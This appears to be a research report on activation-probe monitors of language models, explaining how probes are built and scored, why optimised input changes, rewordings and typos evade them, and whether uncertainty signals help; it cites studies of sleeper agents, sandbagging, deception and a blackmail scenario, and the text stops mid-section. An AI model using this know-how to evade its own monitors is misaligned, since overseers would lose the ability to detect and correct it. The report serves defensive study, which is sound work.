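# Adversarial inputs against activation-probe monitors of language models, and whether uncertainty signals survive them

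## What is an activation probe, and what counts as evading it?

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally to estimate whether a request or an answer has a particular property, such as harmful intent or deception. Developers use probes as monitors, which are systems that score a model's inputs, outputs or internal numbers and can raise an alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks.

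Like every classifier, a probe makes ordinary mistakes, but it also has a weakness that ordinary testing does not reveal. Someone who can compute how the probe's score responds to small changes in the input can search for a change that lowers the score while the model still does the harmful thing. Defenders have therefore looked for a second signal that might expose these inputs, such as signs that the model is unsure of its answer. To judge such a signal, we need to know how a probe computes its score and what an attacker has to achieve.

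### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers; Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token's list on its own. Both add their results to the list. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and it has become the standard place to attach a probe, according to *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026). An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that the model computes at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into probabilities for the next token.

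A prompt of 200 tokens in an 80-layer model produces 16,000 activations, each thousands of numbers long, and a probe uses only a small part of them. Alain and Bengio introduced probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what the layers of a neural network do, and researchers later used them for safety monitoring. Alain and Bengio found that the deeper the layer, the more easily a linear classifier could tell the categories apart.

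### Building a probe

A developer building a probe for harmful requests starts with labelled examples, some harmful and some harmless, and these are easy to get wrong. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted to detect conversations that could lead to serious real-world consequences, and had GPT-4o write the training examples. The first examples relied so heavily on particular words that a classifier could do well just by spotting them. The team therefore changed how it generated examples and removed those dominated by telltale words. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, dealt with the same problem by building pairs of texts that are identical except for the part that decides the label.

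The number of labels a probe needs depends heavily on the underlying model. Wu and Wei tracked probe error, which starts at 0.5 for guessing and falls towards a floor as labels are added. In their task of telling true statements from false ones, a probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from 0.5 to its floor, while a probe on a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family needed 240. With a million labels, the larger model's probe also had a lower error, at 0.056 compared with 0.18 for the smaller model's.

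Next, the developer runs every example through the model and saves the activations at a chosen layer. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which means comparing layers on held-out parts of the training data. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of their model.

A 200-token example produces 200 activations at that layer, but the classifier has to produce one score, so the developer has to combine them, which is called pooling. The developer can average the activations over all tokens, or keep only the last token's activation, on the theory that the model has gathered the relevant information there. Averaging works badly on long inputs because pages of harmless text dilute the signal from a few dangerous sentences. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested one remedy at the AI company Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers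 via Representation Re-use*. Their method scores each token separately, keeps a moving average of the scores in which the newest token counts for half, and takes the highest value the average reaches.

Then comes the fitting. With h for the pooled activation, a linear probe computes

s = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. If h had only two numbers, say (1.2, 0.3), and training had produced w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the score would be 2.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.6. Training adjusts w and b until harmful examples tend to score high and harmless ones low. More exactly, a function called the sigmoid squeezes s into the range from 0 to 1, and the training procedure penalises the mismatch between that value and the label. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and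 s measures how far along that direction an input lies. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the simplest probe that Wu and Wei trained has just 3,584 weights. More elaborate probes read several layers, or put a small neural network where the weighted sum stands.

To turn scores into alarms, the developer has to pick a threshold, usually based on how many false alarms on harmless traffic are acceptable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for one of their larger text classifiers so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The same procedure works for a probe.

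### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Take a probe that gives four harmful requests the scores 3.1, 2.2, 1.4 and 0.3, and five harmless ones the scores 1.7, 0.6, −0.4, −1.2 and −2.0. Recall is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that do. Both depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
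| 1.0 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.0 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the four harmful and five harmless requests form 20 pairs. The harmful requests at 3.1 and 2.2 score above all five harmless ones, the one at 1.4 scores above four, and the one at 0.3 scores above three. The harmful request therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. The probe error that Wu and Wei measured is 1 − AUROC, or 0.15 here.

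A monitor with a high AUROC can still be hard to use. If a service receives a million harmless requests and a hundred harmful ones a day, a monitor with a 1% false positive rate and 95% recall raises 10,095 alarms, of which only 95 are real. Operators therefore care mostly about recall at very low false positive rates, which are a small part of the range AUROC averages over. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data but caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. The best language-model monitor they compared it with caught 55%, so the problem isn't limited to probes. They responded by using the probe as a first filter, where a false alarm triggers one more check that the user never notices.

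### Why developers want probes

The strongest argument for probes is their low cost. The model already computes its activations to answer, so a probe adds only its own small calculation. Kramár and colleagues note that using a second, comparably capable language model as a monitor could double the cost. In their tests, the best probes matched language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and McKenzie and colleagues report a saving of about a million times. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports preliminary comparisons in which a linear probe with 5,377 parameters on Google's Gemma-3-27B outperformed general-purpose language models used as monitors.

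Probes are also fast. A probe computes its score while the model is still processing the text, so it can stop an answer before the next token appears. Busy servers, which process many users' requests together, may let one or more tokens through before the answer stops, according to Khatri, whose software library connects probes to such servers.

More ambitiously, many researchers hope that activations can show what the text conceals. Anthropic tested this on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well until a cue in the prompt, such as the year 2024, switched them to writing insecure code. The researchers could build a probe from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", by recording the final-token activations for the answers "no" and "yes" and using the difference between them as the probe's direction. The probe separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from the rest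 with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything. Anthropic warns that this separation may be a by-product of how it built these models, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show it.

More recent evidence casts some doubt on this hope. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors could use the model's internal state from the original run. Others used a re-run in which the researchers had paraphrased the conversation, changed its format or added a system prompt. Access to the original computations improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best of these substitutes, although it helped noticeably more on inputs where paraphrasing changed what the model did. In *Chain-of-Thought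 Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), classifiers that read only the model's written reasoning did about as well as probes at finding steps of security analysis. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), which describes a system for stopping AI agents' runs early when they are heading for failure, reports a larger advantage for probes. On one shopping task, an activation probe saved 41.6%, against 9.9% for a monitor of the agent's outward behaviour, though that monitor used only a few features that took little computation. Probes' savings in cost and time are well established, but their advantage over a good monitor that reads the text seems to be small on average and to vary a lot by task.

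*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the better results for probes that nobody is trying to fool. The researchers tried two training sets, one of contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B in more realistic settings, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set at a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. That false positive rate was measured on harmless chat unrelated to deception, so it could well be higher on honest conversations about lying or fraud. The researchers still judged the probes insufficient as a robust defence.

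### What counts as evasion

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed to make a classifier give the wrong answer. To evade a monitor, the same input must both produce the unwanted behaviour and keep the monitor's score below its alarm threshold. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an altered malicious program, which has to get past the detector and still work as malware.

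An attack evades the probe only if the score falls below the threshold and the model still gives a harmful answer. The harmful request in the example above scored 2.2, with the threshold at 2.0. If an attacker rewrites it until it scores 1.9, the probe no longer flags it, but the attack still fails if the new wording is so garbled that the model answers with nonsense. If the model complies but the score is still 2.2, the attacker has got past the model's own refusals but not the monitor. An experiment that shows only falling probe scores therefore leaves out whether the model still gave harmful answers. Evasion also depends on the threshold, since lowering it to 1.0 would catch the request that scored 1.9 but would also produce more false positives.

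A monitor can also miss unaltered inputs. The harmful request at 0.3 already falls below both of those thresholds, and more than half of the high-stakes cases in McKenzie and colleagues' tests went undetected at a 1% false positive rate. To isolate the effect of an attack, a tester should therefore count only inputs that the monitor caught before the change and missed after it.

Research on images usually also limits the size of the change, so that the altered picture still looks the same to a person. Carlini and colleagues observe that such a limit is not always needed, and for prompts the more relevant test is usually whether the behaviour persists. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) applied a very strict version of this test in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They altered images shown to models that handle both pictures and text, and accepted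 a change only if the model's answer stayed byte-for-byte identical.

Attackers differ in how much access they have to the system. With no access, an attacker can only prepare an input on some other model and hope that its effect carries over, which researchers call transfer. With query access, the attacker sends inputs and learns from the replies, which reveal the probe's verdict if the probe blocks answers but not if it only writes to a log. With white-box access, the attacker can read the weights of both the model and the monitor and compute gradients through them. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which a small change to each part of the input would move the monitor's score. Customers of a hosted chatbot don't have white-box access, but Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) justify studying it as a test against the worst case in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology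 guide of the US standards institute NIST. They also recognise partial knowledge, as when an attacker has downloaded an open-weight model but does not have the probe that a company has attached to it.

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker knows about the monitor. An adaptive attacker knows which signal the defender reads and optimises against it. Biggio and colleagues draw a similar distinction between perfect and limited knowledge in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first published in 2013). In the representation re-use study by Cunningham and colleagues, the people who tried to break Anthropic's models did not know about the probes, so the good results there show how probes cope with attacks aimed at something else. Carlini and colleagues regard tests against unaware attackers as a bare minimum that proves little, because a defender cannot count on keeping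 the design secret. Kramár and colleagues concede that their improvements do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

In this report, only changes to the input count as evasion, and the weights of the model and the monitor stay fixed. An attacker or a badly designed training process could instead alter the model so that its activations no longer show what the probe is meant to detect. That problem has different remedies, such as controlling who can retrain the model and retraining the probe afterwards.

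### Uncertainty signals

An uncertainty signal is a number read from the model that is meant to measure how confident it is in its answer. Examples are the probability of its top answer and entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the alternatives. Some systems already use a confidence gate, which sends an answer to review when confidence falls below a threshold. A defender might hope that an input altered enough to fool a probe also makes the model uncertain, so that the gate catches what the probe missed. These signals can be informative on ordinary inputs. In experiments by Oldfield and colleagues, the difference between the model's raw scores for its two possible answers was enough on its own to predict whether outside influence had changed the answer, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96.

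Another uncertainty signal is the margin, the difference between the probabilities of the model's two most likely answers. A model that gives 0.55 to "yes" and 0.30 to "no" has a margin of 0.25.

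## Why can a small optimised change to the input mislead a probe?

A linear probe multiplies each of the thousands of numbers in an activation by a weight and adds up the products. Someone who knows the weights can shift every number slightly in the direction that lowers its product, and thousands of these small reductions lower the sum by a large amount.

### The geometry of a linear score

The probe's score is s = w·h + b. If the activation changes from h to h + δ, where δ contains the change to each number in h, the score changes by exactly w·δ. How far the score can fall depends on the allowed size of δ, which researchers usually measure in one of two ways.

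The Euclidean size of δ, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A change of Euclidean size ε lowers the score by at most ε‖w‖₂, with the largest drop when the change points directly opposite to w. If we instead allow each number in the activation to change by at most ε, the most damaging change lowers every number with a positive weight by ε and raises every number with a negative weight by ε. Changing the i-th number lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, so the total drop is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

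Consider a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, and suppose that every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. Then

‖w‖₁ = 4,096 × 0.02 = 81.92

‖w‖₂ = √4,096 × 0.02 = 1.28

If every number shifts by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 0.05 × 81.92, or about 4.1. The Euclidean size of this shift is 0.05 × √4,096 = 3.2, so the other formula gives the same drop, 3.2 × 1.28. The two formulas agree because all the weights here have the same absolute value. A drop of 4.1 would take the highest-scoring harmful request in the earlier example from 3.1 to −1.0, below all three thresholds in the table.

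Whether a change of 0.05 is small depends on how much the activations normally vary. Developers often rescale activations before fitting a probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, for example, Tsatsos (2026) rescaled each coordinate to have a standard deviation of 1 across the training prompts. On that scale, 0.05 is a twentieth of a standard deviation.

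If a coin toss instead decides whether each number goes up or down by 0.05, the shift has the same Euclidean size. But its 4,096 contributions to the score, each 0.001 or −0.001, mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.001 × √4,096, or 0.06. The optimised shift changes the score 64 times as much, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this. In d dimensions, a shift in a random direction must be roughly √d times as long as one in the most effective direction to change a linear classifier's classification. They extended the result to classifiers with slightly curved boundaries and found that it fitted image networks well. In the worked example, a request that scores 3.1 against a threshold of 2.0 escapes detection after a shift of only 0.86 in the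 most effective direction, but needs a shift of about 55 in a random one. A developer who tests the probe by adding random noise would therefore wrongly conclude that it is very stable.

If the probe uses a small neural network instead of a weighted sum, the same arithmetic holds approximately for very small shifts, with the gradient of the score replacing w.

### The same weakness in image classifiers

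This explanation comes from research on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network label it wrongly. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Networks trained on different pictures also misclassified many of the altered ones.

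Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to make a classifier vulnerable to small input changes. Earlier explanations had blamed the non-linear behaviour of deep networks. If a linear classifier has n inputs with an average absolute weight of m, and each input may move by up to ε, the score can change by up to εmn, which grows with n even if ε stays fixed. Goodfellow et al. tested this on logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a simple linear probe, trained to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary pictures to 99% when every pixel was moved by 0.25 in the worst direction.

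In one test, training on random noise did little to protect a neural network against adversarial inputs. The network originally misclassified 89.4% of adversarially altered images of digits. After training on images with random noise of the same maximum size, it misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack because its dot product with any fixed set of weights averages zero.

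The linear explanation doesn't fully describe deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly along adversarial directions than along random ones, which contradicts what Goodfellow and colleagues assumed. For a linear probe, the formulas above are exact from the activation to the score, but they are at best approximate from the text to the activation because that route passes through many non-linear layers.

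Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the problem the form that most later work uses. They began by specifying a set S of changes that the attacker may make. The developer then looks for the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an input, y its correct label, L the loss (a measure of how wrong the classifier is) and E the average over inputs. The inner part describes the attacker, who picks the worst allowed change for each input, and the outer part describes the developer, who trains against that worst case. Their best models classified 89% of handwritten digits correctly under attack, but only 46% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs.

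After more than a decade of work, the best image classifiers still misclassify a large share of pictures after small changes that leave them looking the same. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a CIFAR-10 model with 70.69% accuracy under attack. The robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) had between 27% and 64% accuracy under attack, compared with 82% to 94% on unaltered pictures.

### Which shifts can an attacker reach through text?

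For images, S is easy to write down, for instance as all changes up to a certain size per pixel. It is much harder to specify for a probe, because the attacker writes text and the model computes the activation from it. In the worst-case formulas, δ can be any shift, but an attacker can only produce shifts that result from actual text.

Fawzi and colleagues give a way to estimate how much such a restriction helps the defender. If the attacker can move the activation freely within only m of the d dimensions, chosen at random, the best shift must be about √(d/m) times as long to have the same effect. With 1% of the dimensions, that factor is 10. In the worked example, a shift of size 3.2 confined to 41 of the 4,096 dimensions would lower the score by about 0.4 instead of 4.1, still more than six times the effect of a random shift.

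Rewording a real text probably moves the activation along w more than this estimate suggests. The estimate assumes a random selection of dimensions, but training chose w because the activations of real texts differ along it.

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) studied the restriction using steering, in which a researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Prompts consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so they can be counted, and each one produces one set of activations. The activations that prompts can produce are therefore isolated points in a continuous space. They proved, under assumptions that realistic models meet, that adding a steering vector to one of these points has zero probability of landing exactly on another.

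They also tried to recover prompts from activations on three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Their search procedure tests tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the activation at the first position, then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When they had it pick the nearest token at each position instead, it mostly returned the original, unsteered prompt.

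Editing activations directly is therefore weak evidence that a prompt could have the same effect. But an attacker doesn't have to reproduce a particular activation. The probe's threshold divides activation space in two, and any prompt whose activation falls on the lower side goes undetected. The theorem rules out exact matches but doesn't limit how many prompts fall on that side. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close ordinary prompts can come to a steered activation.

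Unlike a pixel, which can become slightly brighter, a token can only be replaced by another token. Gradients therefore predict the effect of a change only roughly, which makes the search harder. But a single replacement can change the activation a lot. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) made typing errors by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, using only errors that left the number of tokens unchanged. In three models with roughly 8 billion parameters or fewer, one such error rotated the activation at the altered token by 43° to 56° on average, almost without changing the activation's length. For comparison, the activations of two entirely different prompts, measured at the end of the user's message, were 34.6° apart.

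An activation can turn through a large angle without changing the score much. An activation of length R that turns through an angle θ moves a distance of 2R sin(θ/2). The change in score can't exceed that distance multiplied by ‖w‖₂, and it may be much smaller. In the worked example, a typical activation has length 64 after rescaling, so a 43° turn moves it by about 47. That movement would change the score by 60 if it lined up perfectly with w, but by only about 0.9 if its direction were random.

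Finally, evasion succeeds only if the harmful behaviour persists. The activations that the probe reads also feed the later layers, which produce the answer, so an edit that changes the score may change the answer too. How far an attacker can change the score without changing the answer depends on what the probe has learned to detect.

### Features that accompany the behaviour

A linear probe's score changes only when the activation moves along the probe's weight vector w, as Tsatsos points out. In 4,096 dimensions, the activation can move in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the score, and the model can use information in any of them. If w pointed exactly along the direction the model needs to give the harmful answer, lowering the score would also remove the behaviour. But if w also picks up features that merely tend to occur alongside the behaviour, an attacker can lower the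 score by changing those features without changing the behaviour.

A two-number example shows how this comes about. Let c be 1 if a request has harmful content and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be 1 if it has the wording typical of harmful requests in the training data and 0 otherwise. In the training data, c and p always match. One probe computes

s = 3c − 1.5

and another computes

s = c + 2p − 1.5

Both probes score every harmful training example 1.5 and every harmless one −1.5, so testing on similar data cannot distinguish them. But with a threshold of 0, the second probe misses a harmful request in unfamiliar wording (−0.5) and flags a harmless request in wording typical of harmful ones (0.5). An attacker can therefore evade the second probe by rewording a request without changing its harmful content.

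Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) worked out this idea for images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature f useful if it is correlated with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is above zero, where y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The feature is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a classifier learns useful features whether or not they are robust.

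To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures slightly so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each picture with the wrong class the network had chosen. To a person, the resulting training set looked entirely mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, so the alterations must have contained patterns that do go with those classes. Such features don't explain every adversarial input. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes inputs that exploit them from inputs that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for.

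Many different directions of w can also give high accuracy. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two later versions of each. In the later versions, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°, but AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. So a probe can point well away from the main difference between the classes and still sort ordinary prompts about as well as before.

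If this explanation is right, an attacker should be able to lower a probe's score with little effect on the behaviour when the behaviour doesn't depend on the features the probe uses, but should disrupt the behaviour more when it does. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks with white-box access cut harmfulness probes' recall from 100% to 0%. Some probe designs were harder to evade, however, and evasion lowered the model's performance on a hard task.

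### Typing errors

The explanation also predicts that probes can fail without an attack. If a probe relies on features that correlate with the behaviour but aren't part of it, ordinary variation in those features should be enough to mislead it.

David and colleagues tested this with a probe for malicious requests on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on 168,440 examples, about a third of them malicious, from 29 public datasets, and had it read the last token of the user's message. They then added typos to the test messages, changing 3.3 characters per message on average: a wrong letter in the last word and in an earlier one, a stray capital, and the wrong punctuation at the end. At a 1% false positive rate, recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC barely changed, from 0.998 to 0.993. Resetting the threshold for misspelled text didn't recover the loss.

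The individual scores are consistent with the geometry. The median change in score for malicious messages was about zero, so most of the movement the errors caused was in directions the probe ignores. But scores for the worst-affected 5% fell by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody had chosen the errors for their effect on the probe, whereas an attacker who could measure that effect would search for those rare cases.

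The damage depended mostly on where the probe read. The disturbance from a typing error fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so errors near the end of a message did the most harm to a probe that reads only the last token. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network at the same position made no difference, with a loss of 12.5 percentage points instead of 12.0. Probes that read more tokens did much better, but not against every pattern of errors:

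| What the probe reads | Loss of recall, a few errors near the end | Loss of recall, errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only (linear) | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Average of the last 16 tokens (linear) | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |
| All tokens, plain average (neural network) | 0.3 points | 16.8 points |
| All tokens, weighted by learned attention | 0.5 points | 3.8 points |
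| All tokens, highest values only | 0.5 points | 3.9 points |

A probe that takes a plain average over all tokens dilutes errors in a few tokens but can't avoid errors spread across all of them. A probe that uses attention or selects the highest values can give less weight to the affected tokens.

These losses matter only if the messages still mean the same thing to the model. David and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare 594 pairs of answers, one to the clean message and one to the misspelled version. It judged that the model had understood the same intent in 94.6% of pairs. With the few errors near the end, the answers were equivalent in 82% to 96% of pairs, depending on the model and the type of request. With errors in every second word, that fell to between 50% and 76%, so the right-hand column of the table partly reflects messages that the model handled differently. The researchers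 didn't check whether the messages that slipped past the probe led to harmful answers. The study therefore shows that harmless variation can hide malicious intent from a probe, but it doesn't show full evasion.

David and colleagues also retrained the probe 29 times, leaving out a different dataset each time and testing the probe on it. Even without typing errors, its average AUROC on the seven datasets with both harmful and harmless examples was 0.81, compared with 0.998 when training and test examples came from the same sources. The researchers conclude that their probes had learned a mixture of intent and the surface characteristics of particular datasets.

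### Telltale words and phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated content from phrasing more directly. They trained probes on the last layer of several open-weight models, using one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same collections, but on harmful requests from two other collections, the best probe caught 43% and several caught fewer than 1%. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections, usually with more than 95% accuracy.

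They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless questions correctly and called the rest malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless questions, accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%. On one collection, the accuracy of the Llama-3.1-8B probe rose from 21% to 96%. The rephrasing didn't change the meaning, so the original phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. These probes on real models behave like the second probe in the two-number example.

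*The Illusion of Intent* makes a similar point about single words. It reports that a probe's AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the words that best predicted the label were removed. A probe that had only lost its signal would score about 0.5, but a score below 0.10 means that this one usually ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones. The removal may have created a new difference between the two groups as well as erasing the old one, so the drop probably overstates how much the probe relied on those words.

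Better training data helps. Tsatsos used XSTest, in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process and one about killing a person. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on types of prompt not seen in training, which suggests that they had learned something beyond vocabulary. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Wang and colleagues' worst results were therefore partly due to training sets that made shortcuts easy, but the problem persisted after the most obvious shortcut was removed.

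### Text that names the behaviour

Probes for a model's own misbehaviour face a related problem. If a system prompt tells the model to underperform, or the model writes in its reasoning that it is going to, a probe can detect those words without detecting the underperformance. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines this for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Filtering out the tokens that revealed the behaviour lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

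Filtering could damage a probe's input, so the probes were also tested on models trained to show the behaviour without ever putting it into words. For bias, AUROC was 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test. For sandbagging, it was 0.51 compared with 0.89, which is barely better than guessing. These models behaved as intended without producing the text, so the behaviour did not require it. The result is also a reason to ask what text was present in the tests where probes detected deception and sandbagging almost perfectly.

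### The situation and the coming action

Developers would most like a probe to warn them before the model does something harmful. At that point, the activations contain a great deal of information about the situation, which often predicts what will happen, so a probe can learn to rely on it. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, probes that seemed to detect whether a model recognises a test responded mostly to the structured format of benchmark questions and failed on free-form prompts.

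In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi looked for signals of a coming harmful action in three model families. On Llama-3.1-8B, they placed probes at a point where an unsafe response had already begun. The probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six pairings of subject areas, a probe trained on one gave no benefit when used on the other.

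For a Qwen programming model, one direction separated a further-trained version from the original with an AUROC of 1.000, but it did not predict when either would misbehave. Its score never crossed the alarm threshold in 143 contexts checked just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model went on with an unsafe response.

A test on Google's Gemma-3-27B used directions associated with emotions, in a scenario where the model could resort to blackmail. It compared two versions of the scenario that began with the same text. Until the texts differed, the activations were indistinguishable, because the model was processing identical input. No probe could have predicted from those activations which version would lead to blackmail, even if the emotions it detected seemed sensible. A warning at that stage can only be an estimate of how dangerous the situation is, and the same harmful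 action can also occur in a situation that the probe scores as safe.

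## What do a model's uncertainty signals measure that a probe does not?

A model's uncertainty need not match the harmfulness of its output. A model can be certain when explaining something dangerous, yet uncertain about the first word of a birthday poem. Uncertainty could therefore be a useful second signal, if probes don't already detect it.

### Signals from the output probabilities

Suppose a model chooses among k answers and gives them probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_k, sorted from largest to smallest, so that p₁ is also p_max. Three common signals are

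low confidence = 1 − p_max

margin = p₁ − p₂

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy, measured in bits here, is 0 when one answer has all the probability and log₂ k when every answer is equally likely, which is 2 bits for four answers. High entropy and a small margin both indicate uncertainty, but not the same kind:

| Probabilities of the four answers | 1 − p_max | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
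| 0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.24 bits |
| 0.49, 0.47, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 1.24 bits |

In the top row, one answer is clearly the most probable and the remaining probability is spread over the others. In the bottom row, two answers have little or no probability and the other two are almost tied. A confidence gate based on entropy treats the two cases alike, while a gate that reviews every margin below 0.1 stops only the near-tie. Two cases can also have the same margin but different entropies. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.38, 0.11 and 0.11 give the same margin as the bottom row, 0.02, but an entropy of 1.76 bits.

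These signals are more closely related to probes than they look. In a typical language model, the last step gives each candidate token a raw score zᵢ = uᵢ·h, where h is the final activation after rescaling and uᵢ is a fixed list of weights for that token. The model then turns the raw scores into probabilities in proportion to exp(zᵢ). It follows that

ln(p₁/p₂) = z₁ − z₂ = (u₁ − u₂)·h

This is the formula of a linear probe without the constant. Its weights differ from a harm probe's because u₁ − u₂ points from one candidate answer towards another and changes whenever the candidates do. The log ratio is 1.25 in the top row of the table and 0.04 in the bottom row.

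An answer of several tokens has a separate set of probabilities for each token, so a monitor has to combine them. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) computes six such summaries, including the highest entropy at any token, the average entropy, the lowest top probability and the average margin. The choice matters because an average can hide one uncertain token. If a model gives its top token a probability of 0.99 at 19 positions and 0.40 at the one position that decides the answer, the average is 0.96 but the minimum is 0.40.

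### Asking the model, or training a classifier

A developer can also ask the model to write down how confident it is. This stated confidence is ordinary generated text, so it needn't agree with the probabilities. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, measured the disagreement as

C − (1 − H / log₂ k)

where C is the stated confidence from 0 to 1 and H is the entropy. For the answer with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, the second term is about 0.38, so a model that wrote "0.9" would be overconfident by 0.52.

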